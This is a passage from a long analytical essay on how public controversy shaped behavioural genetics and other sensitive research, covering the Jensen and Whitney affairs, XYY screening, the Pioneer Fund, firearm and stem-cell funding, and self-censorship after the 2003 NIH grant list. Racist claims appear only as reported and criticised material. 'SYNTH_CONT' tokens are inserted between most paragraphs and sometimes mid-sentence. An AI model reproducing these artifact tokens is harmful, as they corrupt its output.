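Willoughby and colleagues, who are behavioural geneticists, make a claim like Dunn's about their own field, writing that the postwar vilification of eugenics "chilled genetic research on behavior for decades". Their account of Minnesota suggests that many psychologists had already turned away from heredity before Nazi crimes gave them a further reason to avoid it. In the 1920s the psychologist John B. Watson boasted that he could train any healthy infant to become a doctor or a thief, whatever its ancestry. The psychologist Paul Meehl remembered the 1930s as a time when "almost all social science was anti-hereditarian".

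Reluctance to study human heredity also eased fairly soon. Loehlin (2009), in *History of Behavior Genetics*, dates the discipline for convenience from a 1960 textbook, and Willoughby and colleagues describe graduate programmes starting that decade at Colorado, Texas and Minnesota. The founders wanted to study heredity without reviving eugenics. In an early volume of essays, quoted in New Scientist, they predicted that race would interest them little because research on it was "procedurally difficult, politically dangerous, and personally repugnant". Dobzhansky, one of the founders, liked to say that differences aren't deficits. The founders cared very much about the reputation of genetics, and they entered the field partly to improve it.

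The founders still wanted their work to be relevant. When Gerald McClearn proposed an institute for the subject at Colorado, he wrote that inherited differences in learning ability and personality had implications "for education, for law, and, indeed, for most social institutions". The Institute for Behavioral Genetics now thinks this promise appealed to the university's regents. But because the founders had offered to inform education and law, they could not easily decline to discuss race when others raised it.

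### What Jensen's article did

In 1969, Arthur Jensen published a 123-page article on race and IQ in the Harvard Educational Review. It drew heavily on behavioural genetics and dismissed programmes such as Head Start, which offered preschool education to poor children. Panofsky calls what followed "perhaps the most widely covered academic controversy ever". In his account, some behavioural geneticists then left the field and the rest united to defend it.

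The membership figures of the Behavior Genetics Association (BGA) complicate this picture. Loehlin, a University of Texas psychologist who was the BGA's first treasurer and later its president, records that 44 people answered the initial mailing about a possible society. The organisers met in March 1970, the year after Jensen's article, and the journal Behavior Genetics began the same year. The association had 69 paid-up members at its first formal meeting in April 1971, and Dobzhansky took office as president in 1972. By 2004 it had 270 regular members and 109 associates, most of them graduate students.

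Behavioural geneticists gained a society and a journal during the worst of the controversy, and the society's membership then grew more than fivefold in 33 years. The controversy plainly did not drive everyone out of the field. But many scientific societies grew in that period, and we cannot tell without a comparison whether this one would have grown faster without the controversy.

The journal's composition did change. Loehlin compared its first volume, from 1970, with its 2005 volume. In 1970, 17 of the 26 papers concerned animals, nearly all of them rodents, and seven concerned people. In 2005, 23 of the 66 papers concerned animals, 28 concerned people, and most of the rest were about statistical methods. Animal work fell from about two thirds of the journal to about one third. The number of animal papers rose slightly, so the shift came from a fourfold increase in human work rather than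 from animal researchers leaving. Two volumes 35 years apart cannot show when the change took place, and by 2005 researchers could also send their work to newer journals.

Counts of this kind also miss scientists who do behavioural genetics but never joined the field, and so did not leave it. One mouse researcher told Panofsky about colleagues who disable genes in mice and watch how the animals' behaviour changes. That is behavioural genetics by any sensible definition, but they "don't see themselves as behavior geneticists", seldom send papers to the field's journals, and never came to BGA meetings although he tried to get them there. A fruit fly researcher said much the same about her own area.

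The fly researcher blamed the race controversy, but animal and human researchers also do rather different science. Twin researchers estimate how much of the variation in a population goes with genetic differences, while mouse researchers can remove a gene and look for changes in the brain. Someone who wants to know how brains work may prefer working with neuroscientists, regardless of what Jensen wrote. Panofsky did too few interviews to show how much each reason contributed.

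Geneticists outside the field also kept their distance, even as critics, so the people best equipped to correct errors in genetics were mostly absent from the debates on race and IQ. Jon Beckwith, the microbiologist from the Sociobiology Study Group, has argued that some stayed out partly because they were wary of being linked with a stigmatised topic. The geneticist David Botstein explained his colleagues' silence about *The Bell Curve* differently, saying the book was "so stupid that it is not rebuttable".

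### From the ethics committee to the Whitney affair

Criticism inside the association continued after 1969. *Autobiographical Notes*, a memoir by a rat researcher who was secretary of the BGA's ethics committee, describes how members worried about the misuse of genetics set up the committee in 1979. It held a workshop at the Chicago meeting a year later. The secretary wrote in a letter afterwards that 89 of the roughly 120 people at the conference attended, and that 30 of them spoke. The psychologist Lee Willerman defended IQ research against vigorous attack from Jerry Hirsch, a fruit fly geneticist, and Lee Ehrman, a former president of the association. Several of Hirsch's students joined the committee.

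The letter-writer had helped organise the workshop and was naturally pleased with it. But three quarters of the conference came to argue about ethics, which does not fit well with the idea that Jensen's article had silenced everyone. The memoir also records one departure of the kind described in the arithmetic. Its author gave up behavioural genetics after the 1982 meeting for fear that the research would help produce new weapons. The reason had nothing to do with race, but the field lost one of the members most worried about its consequences.

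The association faced a harder test in 1995, when Glayde Whitney, who studied taste in mice at Florida State University, organised a symposium on group differences for the annual meeting. *The Bell Curve* was still controversial, and Rushton had added to the controversy with *Race, Evolution, and Behavior*, which ranked human races by intelligence and self-restraint. At the symposium, Jensen, Rushton and the psychologist David Rowe argued that racial differences were genetic. Loehlin gave a cautious talk against such research, asking in his title whether they should bother with it.

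In his presidential address, Whitney answered with an emphatic yes. According to Panofsky, he cited a relation between international crime rates and the proportion of black people in the population, and accused anyone who denied his argument of "marx-itis". He then applied the label to audience members who had criticised race research. Some listeners were embarrassed that the banquet staff, most of whom were black, had to hear the speech. Executive committee members sitting at Whitney's table walked out.

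In the following weeks some members demanded that the association censure or expel Whitney for using the presidency to endorse a racist view. Others replied that intellectual freedom required leaving him alone, and they prevailed. Wim Crusio and Pierre Roubertoux, who both studied the neurogenetics of mice, resigned from the board. Roubertoux had been due to become president, but he and a number of others left for the newly formed International Behavioural and Neural Genetics Society. Whitney later wrote the foreword to the autobiography of the white supremacist David Duke.

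In the short run, people who cared about the association's reputation left, and the man who had damaged it received no official penalty. But the loss was not permanent. Loehlin's list of presidents shows Nicholas Martin serving in 1996 and 1997, and Roubertoux in 2007. An association run by people indifferent to racism would probably not have elected him. Martin had called it "galling" that one insensitive person could undo the members' efforts to stay out of politics.

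Panofsky points out that the members who publicly attacked the racial arguments in these years all worked on animals. Hirsch organised critical sessions at two scientific meetings, and Douglas Wahlsten, a mouse researcher, wrote a scathing review of Rushton's book. Their research had little to do with human intelligence, so they could attack this work without endangering their own. But the two sides did not divide strictly by field. Whitney was also an animal researcher, and Loehlin, who argued against studying race at all, was a psychologist.

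### Why members defended people they disagreed with

About two dozen leading behavioural geneticists signed the Wall Street Journal statement on *The Bell Curve*, although many in the field doubted that the available methods could show whether racial gaps were genetic. One senior figure told Panofsky that a prominent and fairly conservative colleague was "livid" at Rushton because the analysis in one of his books was so poor. But when people tried to have Rushton dismissed from his university, many behavioural geneticists defended him, as Wilson did.

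Panofsky's explanation begins with the critics, who tended to denounce all of behavioural genetics and not just particular studies or people. For example, the historian of biology Garland Allen attacked the field in *The Scientist* in February 1989. David Lykken, who worked on the Minnesota twin studies, complained in *Behavior Genetics Research* that Allen had called such work "flagrantly wrong", "dangerous" and even "fascist". According to Lykken, Allen was attacking modern behavioural genetics in general, although he directly mentioned only the Minnesota research.

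A researcher in Lykken's position has little reason to believe that disowning a colleague will satisfy the critics. Critics who think twin studies are fascist will treat an admission that Rushton's work is bad as an admission that everyone's is. So members "circle the wagons", a phrase from Panofsky's book quoted in the *Review of Misbehaving Science*, and this is how people on the left came to protect researchers whose opinions they found distasteful. Internal criticism weakens because it has become hard to distinguish from betrayal. Outsiders then see a field that does not correct its own members, which seems to justify the blanket attack.

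In most sciences, researchers need the good opinion of their direct competitors. Panofsky found that behavioural geneticists mostly wanted recognition in psychology or psychiatry and took one another's approval for granted. He calls this an "inside out" field. Disapproval from other behavioural geneticists did a provocative researcher little harm, and publicity could help a great deal. Dean Hamer's career after the "gay gene" study is Panofsky's best example, though he says it is not typical. According to New Scientist's summary of the book, the prospect of notoriety also attracted new talent.

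There is little evidence for that last claim, which corresponds to the five extra recruits in the arithmetic. One psychologist who was a graduate student in the 1970s remembered a "macho reductionistic attitude about everything" and an expectation that psychology would not exist in twenty years. Another recalled believing that psychologists would not listen "unless you hit them with a two-by-four". Both people stayed in the field, and their recollections describe a quarrel with psychologists about nature and nurture, not race. Nobody surveyed entrants before and after 1969 to see whether their temperament had changed.

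The combativeness did not last, either. The man who remembered the two-by-four told Panofsky that his colleagues had since found it more effective to work with psychologists than to fight them, and he spoke of "giving the field away". Behaviour geneticists offered other researchers their methods and access to their registries of twins and adopted children. Some former opponents accepted, including the psychologist Jerome Kagan, who had published the critique "Inadequate Evidence and Illogical Conclusions" in 1969. This cooperation would be hard to explain if notoriety had filled the field with people who wanted only to fight.

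### Training without departments

Behavioural geneticists shared their methods freely and could not control what other people did with them. Panofsky connects this weakness to how the field trained newcomers. The field had no departments of its own, so nearly everyone learned it while earning a degree in another discipline and then needed a job in that discipline.

Even the Institute for Behavioral Genetics in Colorado, which Loehlin ranks first in the world for teaching and research, does not grant degrees. Graduate students who meet its requirements receive a certificate in addition to a degree from another part of the university. According to its *Unit Overview*, the institute also held week-long workshops in statistical methods every year for 27 years, each with about 100 trainees. Elsewhere, programmes often depended on one or two distinguished people. Loehlin estimates that almost half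 of the BGA's presidents came from such programmes.

As a result, other disciplines largely decided who could enter the field without hurting their career. Young psychologists got more credit for such work in their own discipline than young geneticists did in theirs. McClearn lamented in 1993 that the "parent discipline of genetics hasn't paid any attention to it". The difference in credit helps explain why psychologists so often led the association, even if they were no braver or thicker-skinned than geneticists.

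A week-long workshop can teach newcomers a method, but it does little to give them a shared sense of what counts as careless or irresponsible work. Panofsky made the general point to Public Seminar by quoting his book: "science liberated from structure leads to knowledge in shackles." He means that researchers can think freely only in a well-organised field whose members can enforce its standards.

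The evidence that controversy caused the field's lack of institutional structure is weaker. Interdisciplinary fields often have low status and few posts of their own. Behavioural genetics had barely begun to build institutions when Jensen's article appeared, so there is no long period before the controversy to compare with what came after. Universities may have declined to create departments because the subject was too controversial, or because psychology and genetics departments already covered most of it.

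### The replies

Behavioural geneticists describe their history quite differently. Loehlin calls it "a tale of steady scientific progress", with occasional controversies and setbacks, and says that disputes about group differences are far from central to most of his colleagues' work. The otherwise favourable *Review of Misbehaving Science* similarly cautions that readers of Panofsky's book may come away thinking that controversy consumed these scientists' lives, when it only occasionally interrupted their ordinary work.

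Willoughby and colleagues go further and say that behavioural genetics has become "integral and mainstream" in psychology and psychiatry, and that researchers went to great lengths to test their assumptions and improve their study designs in answer to prominent critics. If that is right, hostile outsiders provided some of the criticism that Panofsky believes members had stopped giving one another. All five work at one of the field's leading centres, so they are not detached judges of its success. But their account is compatible with much of what Panofsky found, since a field can improve its twin studies under pressure and still be unable to discipline a president who makes a racist speech.

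The career of Eric Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, is better evidence against the idea that the field shuts out its internal critics. Turkheimer has long been sceptical about how much genes can explain about complex human behaviour. In *Origin of Race Differences in Intelligence is Not a Scientific Question*, he argues that disputes over race and IQ are not really about empirical data, which he says may be the least popular argument he has ever made. He has nevertheless been president of the Behavior Genetics Association, and in 2024 he won the Dobzhansky prize for lifetime achievement in the field, according to Aftab in *The Unbearable Incoherence of Heritability*. The association is planning an event in his honour on the eve of its 2027 meeting. One celebrated sceptic does not prove that ordinary members speak freely, and an honour in 2024 is little evidence of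 the climate in 1975 or 1995, but his recognition suggests that any habit of mutual defence has weakened since then.

Some readers have doubted Panofsky's framework, which he took from Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist who described sciences as arenas in which people compete for recognition. Isaac Reed, a sociologist then at the University of Virginia, thinks this competition is not the root of the trouble. In *The All Too Human Behavioral Geneticists* (Public Seminar, 2019), he argues that every science of human beings has to treat people both as responsible for their actions and as objects whose actions have causes, and so will keep running into contradictions.

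Reed cites a reversal that Panofsky had noticed. Behavioural geneticists used to present themselves as hard-headed reductionists who would replace soft psychology. After molecular geneticists arrived with an even more reductionist approach, behavioural geneticists began to claim that only they understood the whole person. Panofsky interprets this as a strategy for keeping authority in a precarious position. Reed sees it as a sign of the instability of any human science, and is surprised by psychology's good reputation rather than by behavioural genetics' bad one.

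If Reed is right, who joins the field matters much less, because different recruits would have ended up in similar quarrels. His argument could explain why the controversy never ends. It explains less well why the controversy grew so much worse in 1969, or why neuroscientists, who also look for the causes of human behaviour, have had less of it. Panofsky's account explains both better, but it is difficult to test because it depends on a combination of events that no other field has repeated.

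The *Review of Misbehaving Science* objects that Panofsky discusses at length what responsible behaviour would mean for behavioural geneticists, but not for the outsiders who attacked them. It also raises the question of whether critics should protest differently if sweeping protest rewards provocateurs and drives moderates to defend them, a question Panofsky's book does not answer. Some critics read the book as support for their side. The developmental psychologist Gary Greenberg, in his review of *Misbehaving Science* (2015), welcomed it as a thorough critique of behavioural genetics, a field he considers reductionist and deterministic.

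Later newcomers provide a rough check on whether the subject itself repels people. Shostak and Beckfield describe how a number of social scientists took up genetics in the 2000s and 2010s, and how some of them founded an international consortium in 2011 to pool data on large groups of people. They worked on traits that had caused trouble before, such as aggression and impulsivity. Yet the *Introduction for Social by Nature*, a book about this "social genomics", reported that it had so far provoked no letters to the editor and "nary an angry phone call". Social scientists were evidently willing to study genes and behaviour when they could stay in their own disciplines rather than become behavioural geneticists.

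## Who pays for research after a controversy

Researchers willing to work in a controversial field still need funding. A controversy can stop a single project, cut a whole topic off from public money, or leave the topic to a funder with political aims. Stopped projects attract the most attention, although the two best-known cases in genetics cost the field little money.

### Screening newborn boys in Boston

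Most men have one X and one Y chromosome, but about one in a thousand has an extra Y. In 1965 researchers reported an unusual number of these XYY men in a Scottish secure hospital, and the press was soon writing about a "criminal chromosome". Surveys of prisons and secure hospitals miss every XYY man who has stayed out of trouble. To avoid this problem, researchers can identify XYY boys at birth and follow them as they grow up.

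By 1968 Stanley Walzer, a child psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and the geneticist Park Gerald were testing newborns for extra X and Y chromosomes at the Boston Hospital for Women. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Ending the Test for Extra Chromosomes*, the Justice Department and a federal centre for the study of crime and delinquency gave the project more than $465,000 over eight years. In five years of testing, the researchers found 45 to 50 boys with an extra X chromosome and nearly as many with an extra Y.

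Their opponents came from Science for the People, whose Boston members would attack Wilson's book a year later. Science for the People's *The XYY Controversy (Continued)* (1975) argued that such research blamed social problems on people's genes, and cited a recent review which had concluded that XYY men were probably no more antisocial than other men of similar background. It also objected that the doctors told most parents about the extra chromosome. *Harvard, MIT Scientists Blast Boston Study of Male Genes* (Hewson, 1974) reported that the opponents feared parents who knew might bring about the aggression they had been led to expect.

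The critics' best argument was about consent. At first, parents learned of the test only from a line in the hospital's brochure, and the researchers asked for written consent only after they had found an extra chromosome. By then an anxious mother could hardly refuse help from the doctors who had just told her that her son was abnormal. Walzer later asked for consent before the blood test too, but he still faced the harder problem that telling parents what he was looking for would frighten them about a danger nobody had demonstrated, while not telling them would be deceptive. Frightened parents would also spoil the data, because the researchers visited twice a year to record how the boys behaved.

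According to Science for the People, most members of Harvard Medical School's research committee decided that the study's risks outweighed its benefits. But the committee had no power to stop the study, and its chairman told the faculty that the study was fine. A second committee, which reviewed research on human subjects, approved the study in January 1975 without hearing from the critics, and in March the medical faculty rejected the critics' motion to reopen the case, 199 to 35. The critics complained that junior faculty were afraid to vote openly against powerful clinicians. Meanwhile, two outside groups, the Children's Defense Fund and the Massachusetts Advocacy Center, had taken up the issue of consent and threatened to sue. Walzer stopped screening newborns on 1 May.

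Science for the People claimed credit for ending the screening and said that similar screening had stopped in the rest of the country. Walzer told The Harvard Crimson that the critics had not forced the decision, and that it suited him to concentrate on the boys already in the study. The timing makes it hard to believe that the pressure had no effect, but a long-term study has to stop recruiting at some point. No funder had pulled out, and Walzer went on observing the children. His career also survived, and Harvard Medical School later published a memorial to him of a kind it reserves for full and emeritus professors.

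Researchers therefore lost data on the boys Walzer would have enrolled after May 1975, and whatever other hospitals would have added. That matters because roughly forty XYY boys are enough to reveal a large difference in behaviour but not a modest one. Anyone who wanted to disprove the story of the criminal chromosome also lost out, since a study that began at birth was the fairest test of it. Meanwhile, human geneticists did little to help the public. The American Society of Human Genetics admits in *Facing Our History* that its committee on social issues, set up in 1967, took no public position on stereotypes about XYY men.

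### A conference on genes and crime

The second project was a conference, "Genetic Factors in Crime: Findings, Uses and Implications", which David Wasserman, who taught legal philosophy at the University of Maryland, planned for October 1992. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, agreed to pay for it. The money was only for discussion of the research. According to the grant's description, which the database Grantome reproduces, the conference would bring geneticists together with historians, philosophers and specialists in criminal justice to clarify the "methodological, legal and philosophical issues".

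Critics on two cable talk shows called the conference racist, as Down To Earth's *`Racist` conference* (1992) reported, and dozens of viewers then telephoned NIH to complain. They suspected a covert attack on African Americans, who made up 46 per cent of the country's prisoners. The president of the Association of Black Psychologists called such research "a blatant form of stereotyping and racism" in a later New York Times report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Discover's *Violence, Genes, and Prejudice* raises the practical concern that officials might test minority children selectively, or force people with the wrong gene into treatment. Wasserman shared some of this concern, and told the magazine that such findings were "highly susceptible to abuse and misunderstanding".

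NIH froze the grant, which was worth $78,000 or somewhat over $100,000, depending on the report. The university accused it of giving in to complaints, according to Undark (2025). The organisers eventually got the money back and held the meeting in September 1995 at a conference centre in Queenstown, Maryland. By then the title had become "The Meaning and Significance of Research on Genetics and Criminal Behavior", which no longer implied that genetic factors in crime had been found. Wasserman told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that he did not expect a consensus. Down To Earth's *Crime and genes* (1995) reports that protesters with red flags drowned out the speakers.

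The direct effect was to delay a weekend of talks by three years. The controversy may also have discouraged others from submitting proposals after they saw NIH suspend a grant it had already approved. The New York Times reported in 2011 that criminologists had long rejected or ignored genetics and were only then cautiously returning to it, which is some evidence of avoidance. But the newspaper attributed this to the tainted history of biological theories of crime, which is much older than Wasserman's conference.

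### Did behavioural genetics lose its public money?

Public funders do not appear to have abandoned behavioural genetics after Jensen's 1969 article, which suggests that stopped projects were not typical. New Scientist mentions limited funding, but the field's largest centre, the Institute for Behavioral Genetics in Colorado, had 58 research grants and three training grants in 2003–2004, and its members published 85 journal articles. This is the strongest institution in the field, so we can infer little from it about a lone psychologist elsewhere, but its funders did not consider the whole subject untouchable.

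In 2019 the Institute for Behavioral Genetics was running three NIH training programmes, which it says were sponsored by the national institutes for mental health, ageing and drug abuse. A researcher who studies how genes affect addiction or memory loss can apply to an agency whose job is to reduce these problems. Nobody at NIH has the job of explaining differences in intelligence between healthy people, let alone between races. Behavioural geneticists could therefore get public money to keep studying twins with the same statistical methods, provided that they described a medical problem.

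Geneticists who did not want to join behaviour genetics also benefited from its subject. Panofsky points out that they repeatedly mentioned behaviour when seeking public support for the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA. Daniel Koshland, then editor of the journal Science, wrote editorials suggesting that the results would help society deal with mental illness and deviant behaviour. Few of the project's scientists went on to study these subjects. Talk of genes and behaviour helped the project raise money but made behaviour geneticists' work suspect, probably because only the behaviour geneticists were expected to produce answers soon.

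Even a clear fall in grants would be hard to attribute to the controversy over race and IQ. In the early 1980s, political attacks on behavioural and social science led to deep cuts across those subjects, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Congress to Remember*. A behavioural geneticist who lost a grant in 1982 may have lost it for the same reason as a colleague who studied voting. Members of Congress later tried to eliminate particular grants from the National Institute of Mental Health and failed. The association attributes their failure to the agencies' willingness to defend their work, which NIH had lacked in 1992. The two episodes suggest that a funder's willingness to defend research matters as much as the critics' anger, though the association lobbies for psychologists and so had reason to praise officials who stood firm.

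### Firearms and stem cells

Two American controversies outside behavioural genetics are easier to measure, because in each the government changed its policy on a known date.

In 1993 researchers funded by the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that people who kept a gun at home were nearly three times as likely to be killed there. The National Rifle Association accused the agency of presenting a campaign for gun control as science. In 1996 Congress adopted the Dickey Amendment, named after Representative Jay Dickey of Arkansas, which barred the CDC from spending its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also took $2.6 million from the CDC's budget, the same amount the agency had spent on firearm injuries the year before, and assigned it to brain injuries. Gun research remained legal, but officials took these measures as a warning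 and almost entirely stopped funding it. Congress extended the restriction to the National Institutes of Health in the 2012 budget.

In a 2017 paper in the medical journal JAMA, David Stark and Nigam Shah calculated how much research money each leading cause of death in the United States would be expected to receive, given how many people it killed. Between 2004 and 2015, gun violence research received $22 million of federal money, 1.6 per cent of the $1.4 billion their model predicted, and the number of publications was 4.5 per cent of the prediction. Because the study compares causes of death rather than the years before and after 1996, it cannot isolate the amendment's effect. Funding was already tiny before Congress acted, and the amendment's main effect was to prevent a small field from growing. Even if the CDC had kept spending $2.6 million a year, the total for those twelve years would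 have risen only to about $53 million, still less than 4 per cent of the predicted amount.

The second controversy concerned human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old, which many religious conservatives consider killing. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. The policy was more complicated than a ban, which is what ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank, calls it. The economists Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) studied its consequences in *Growing Stem Cells*. In an earlier version, Furman and colleagues stress that the policy also allowed the first federal money ever for such research. They add that nobody had predicted its exact form. Scientists therefore could not have adjusted their plans in advance, which makes the policy's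 effects easier to measure.

*Growing Stem Cells* uses a method that its abstract calls "difference-in-differences". It uses publications and citations to measure how American work on these cells changed after 2001, and compares that with the change in research that the policy did not affect. Suppose that American scientists had been publishing 100 papers a year on the cells, and that output in similar fields then doubled. We would expect 200 papers. If the Americans published only 125, the shortfall would be 37.5 per cent, even though their output had risen. Historians of behavioural genetics lack this kind of comparison with a similar field.

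The shortfall was 35 to 40 per cent, and most of it fell in the first two years. American research recovered after 2003, and Furman and colleagues found that the recovery came mainly from scientists at elite universities and those with partners abroad. A national total would not show this. Scientists at ordinary state universities often could not raise private money or work with colleagues in countries with looser rules, as those at famous universities could, so the restriction concentrated the field in fewer, richer places.

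Even laboratories with private funds had to spend some of them on separate rooms and second sets of instruments, because nobody could use federal equipment for work on stem cell lines ineligible for federal funding. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, "I'm limiting my effort in this field." Salk was one of the best-endowed institutes in the country, so researchers elsewhere probably cut back more.

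Stem-cell research recovered within a few years, while firearm research took more than twenty. One reason is that the stem-cell rules were clearer. A biologist could look up whether a cell line was on the approved list, but no official could be certain which findings about guns a hostile congressman would call advocacy, so the safest course was to fund nothing. Another reason is that stem-cell research had better-funded support. Patients with diabetes or spinal injuries hoped for cures, and in 2004 California voters approved $3 billion in bonds for the research, more than a thousand times the CDC's old annual budget for firearm injuries. Gun researchers relied on a handful of private sources, including the Joyce Foundation in Chicago, and one researcher, the physician Garen Wintemute, spent more than a million dollars of his own money.

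### The Pioneer Fund

California's voters funded stem-cell research because they wanted cures, and taking the money did not harm the biologists. Researchers on race and intelligence found a very different patron in Wickliffe Draper, the heir to a textile-machinery fortune, who set up the Pioneer Fund in 1937. Its first president, Harry Laughlin, had written the model sterilisation law that several American states and Nazi Germany drew on. Saini's *Draper's Millions* traces Draper's support for race science after the war, beginning with Mankind Quarterly, a journal from 1961. One reviewer wrote that the journal's good articles "cannot justify the publication of the rest".

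After Draper died in 1972, the Pioneer Fund gave much of its money to university researchers. Jensen and Rushton each received more than a million dollars, as did the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, in which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard tested identical twins raised in different families. In 1990 Bouchard and his colleagues reported in Science that about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ among their twins was associated with genetic differences. This is one of the best-known findings in behavioural genetics, and the fund comes first in the paper's list of sponsors.

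Private funding of controversial research can create a cycle that reinforces itself. A public agency turns down a proposal because the topic is too controversial, or the researcher expects a refusal and never applies. The researcher then goes to a private fund that supports the topic for political reasons. Critics find out who paid and conclude that the research was political from the start. Public agencies now have another reason to avoid the topic, and so do colleagues who might have done similar work for different motives. After this happens a few times, most of the researchers still working on the topic are those who do not mind taking the fund's money.

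When *The Bell Curve* appeared in 1994, the journalist Charles Lane counted seventeen people in its bibliography who had written for Mankind Quarterly. His article in the New York Review of Books did the book great damage without depending on any error in its statistics. A few years earlier, the University of Delaware had refused to let the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson accept money from the Pioneer Fund because the fund's purposes conflicted with the university's commitment to racial diversity. Gottfredson appealed, and in 1991 an arbitrator ruled that the university had violated her academic freedom. In 2023, the magazine Distillations was still describing behaviour genetics as a home for race scientists.

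The first step is more doubtful. Draper was looking for scholars to support three decades before Jensen's article, so the fund was not created because public agencies had refused anyone. The 1990 paper also acknowledges support from the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, and several private foundations, so Pioneer money supplemented ordinary funding for Bouchard's twin study. The loop fits research on racial differences better, because public agencies were very reluctant to fund it, but it is hard to say how much they were avoiding a scandal and how much they thought the proposals were bad.

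Recipients have always said that the money did not direct their results. Bouchard said that the Pioneer Fund never tried to influence how he designed or interpreted his study, and nobody has shown otherwise. In 1992 Nancy Pedersen and colleagues, funded by the US National Institute on Aging and the MacArthur Foundation, published a study of older Swedish twins, some of whom had grown up apart. They put the genetic share of variation in general mental ability at about 80 per cent, compared with Bouchard's 70 per cent, which suggests that Pioneer money did not inflate his estimate.

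This is a good defence of the twin study, but not of the fund. A patron who chooses recipients carefully does not need to tell them what to find. If ten psychologists disagree about whether racial gaps in IQ are genetic, and a fund pays only for the work of the two who think they are, the published literature will lean their way even if both are honest. Bouchard's result also concerned differences between individuals, and high heritability among individuals does not show that a gap between groups is genetic. Because the fund supported both lines of research, the twin study's reputation gave credibility to claims about racial gaps that the study could not support.

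Partisan funding can expose researchers to attack even when it doesn't come from the far right. The Joyce Foundation funds both firearm research and gun-control advocacy, and opponents of the research have used the advocacy funding against the scholars the foundation supports. Fields with only two or three funders, such as AI safety, are more vulnerable to controversy over one of them than fields with many.

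### When public money returns

Public money tends to come back when researchers can give their work a medical purpose. That is how the Colorado institute kept its grants and why stem cell research found backers so quickly. But the medical purpose then starts to determine which questions get studied. Research on addiction prospers, and researchers have to fit studies of ordinary personality in around it.

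New technology can make an old subject respectable, or at least make it look different. Criminologists who had avoided genetics began to return to it once scientists had sequenced the human genome and were studying the genetics of traits as varied as alcoholism and party affiliation. The new methods did not resolve the objections raised in 1992, but a young researcher could now present the work as an application of modern genomics rather than a revival of the idea of a criminal chromosome.

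Funding returns fastest after a change of government. President Barack Obama lifted the limits on stem-cell funding in March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. Funding for firearm research depended on Congress. In 2018, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, legislators stated that the CDC was free to study the causes of gun violence. In December 2019, with Democrats in control of the House, Congress gave the CDC and NIH $25 million for this research but left the Dickey Amendment in place. A later government can take restored funding away again, as many NIH grant-holders found in 2025.

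Funding also recovers faster than the number of researchers. In 2013 Wintemute estimated that no more than a dozen experienced researchers in the country had made firearm violence the main subject of their careers. The $25 million was nearly ten times what the CDC had spent in its last year before the amendment, but by the time it arrived, a student who had avoided the subject in 1997 was mid-career in another field.

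## How researchers change their topics and their wording

Scientists may also change their research even when they lose no funding. Suppose a psychologist who studies HIV among sex workers sees politicians attack a colleague's grant. She can continue the project but call the women "at risk" in her next proposal, which changes only the wording. She can change her topic by studying a politically safer group, such as married couples. Or she can abandon the question and not submit the proposal. Researchers reported doing all of these things after a dispute in Congress in 2003, although nobody lost a grant.

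### The list of 157 investigators

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. He said work on devastating diseases deserved the money more, and asked, "who thinks up this stuff?" The House rejected the amendment by two votes. In October, Republicans in Congress questioned the head of NIH, Elias Zerhouni, about ten grants, the original five and five more, and wanted to know what use the research was to medicine. The next day a committee staffer sent Zerhouni's office the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 investigators. Most were for research on sexual behaviour, drug use and other topics related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The Republicans apologised and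 asked NIH to ignore it. Zerhouni reviewed every grant anyway, found them all scientifically sound and cancelled none.

In *The Chilling Effect* (2008), the sociologist Joanna Kempner examined what the investigators did next. In 2005 and 2006 she interviewed 30 of them by telephone for about an hour each, including eight of the ten whose grants had come up in Congress. She used their answers to design a survey and sent it to all 162 people involved, of whom 82 replied.

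Fifty-one per cent of the investigators said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of their proposals. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." The investigators said that NIH project officers often recommended these changes, which most considered cosmetic. A few disagreed, including one who said that if you were honest, an officer's suggestions could amount to "doing a different project".

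In the survey, 24 per cent of researchers changed more than their wording. Seven per cent reframed their studies. One of them stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and turned to sexual health in heterosexual marriages. The other 17 per cent, about 14 people, dropped studies or did not renew them. One team already had reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men, but "kind of sat on that". Four people changed their careers: two took jobs with guaranteed salaries, one left the country, and one gave up academic research.

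About 10 per cent said the controversy had strengthened their commitment to finishing and publicising the research, and some considered a place on the list a "badge of honor". Yet these people also censored themselves. Someone who is defiant about the work can still be careful in the application, which complicates Miller's description of controversial fields as full of unusually courageous people. Kempner found no difference in seniority, tenure, gender or discipline between those who censored themselves and those whom the attack emboldened, though with a sample of 82 people she could have missed one.

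The survey has no comparison group. Researchers often drop projects, and HIV researchers not on the list may have dropped just as many. Kempner counted only the changes that people blamed on the controversy, but they were explaining their decisions two or three years later, and she says the study cannot establish cause. The people who replied may also have been unusual. Three investigators declined to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk, so the bias could go either way. Even if none of the 80 people who did not reply had dropped a study, about 9 per cent of everyone involved would still have done so. The survey also covers only people who had already won a grant, so it cannot show how many students decided to study something else.

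The rewording also made it harder to tell whether the research itself had changed. Anyone who searched NIH's database for "sex workers" after 2003 would have found fewer grants even if the research had continued as before.

### The word lists of 2025

In January 2025 President Trump signed executive orders against "gender ideology" and against programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Federal agencies then began checking grants for related words. The New York Times compiled nearly 200 of these, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The list was never official, and no one automatically lost a grant for using one of the words, but many researchers treated it as a list of banned words. Vague rules encouraged caution, as they had in firearms research. NIH later began screening grants with a text-analysis tool, but Government Executive (2026) reported that staff had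 not received the list of words the tool searched for. Some compiled their own lists from terms that had caused trouble before, such as "racism" and "vaccine acceptance".

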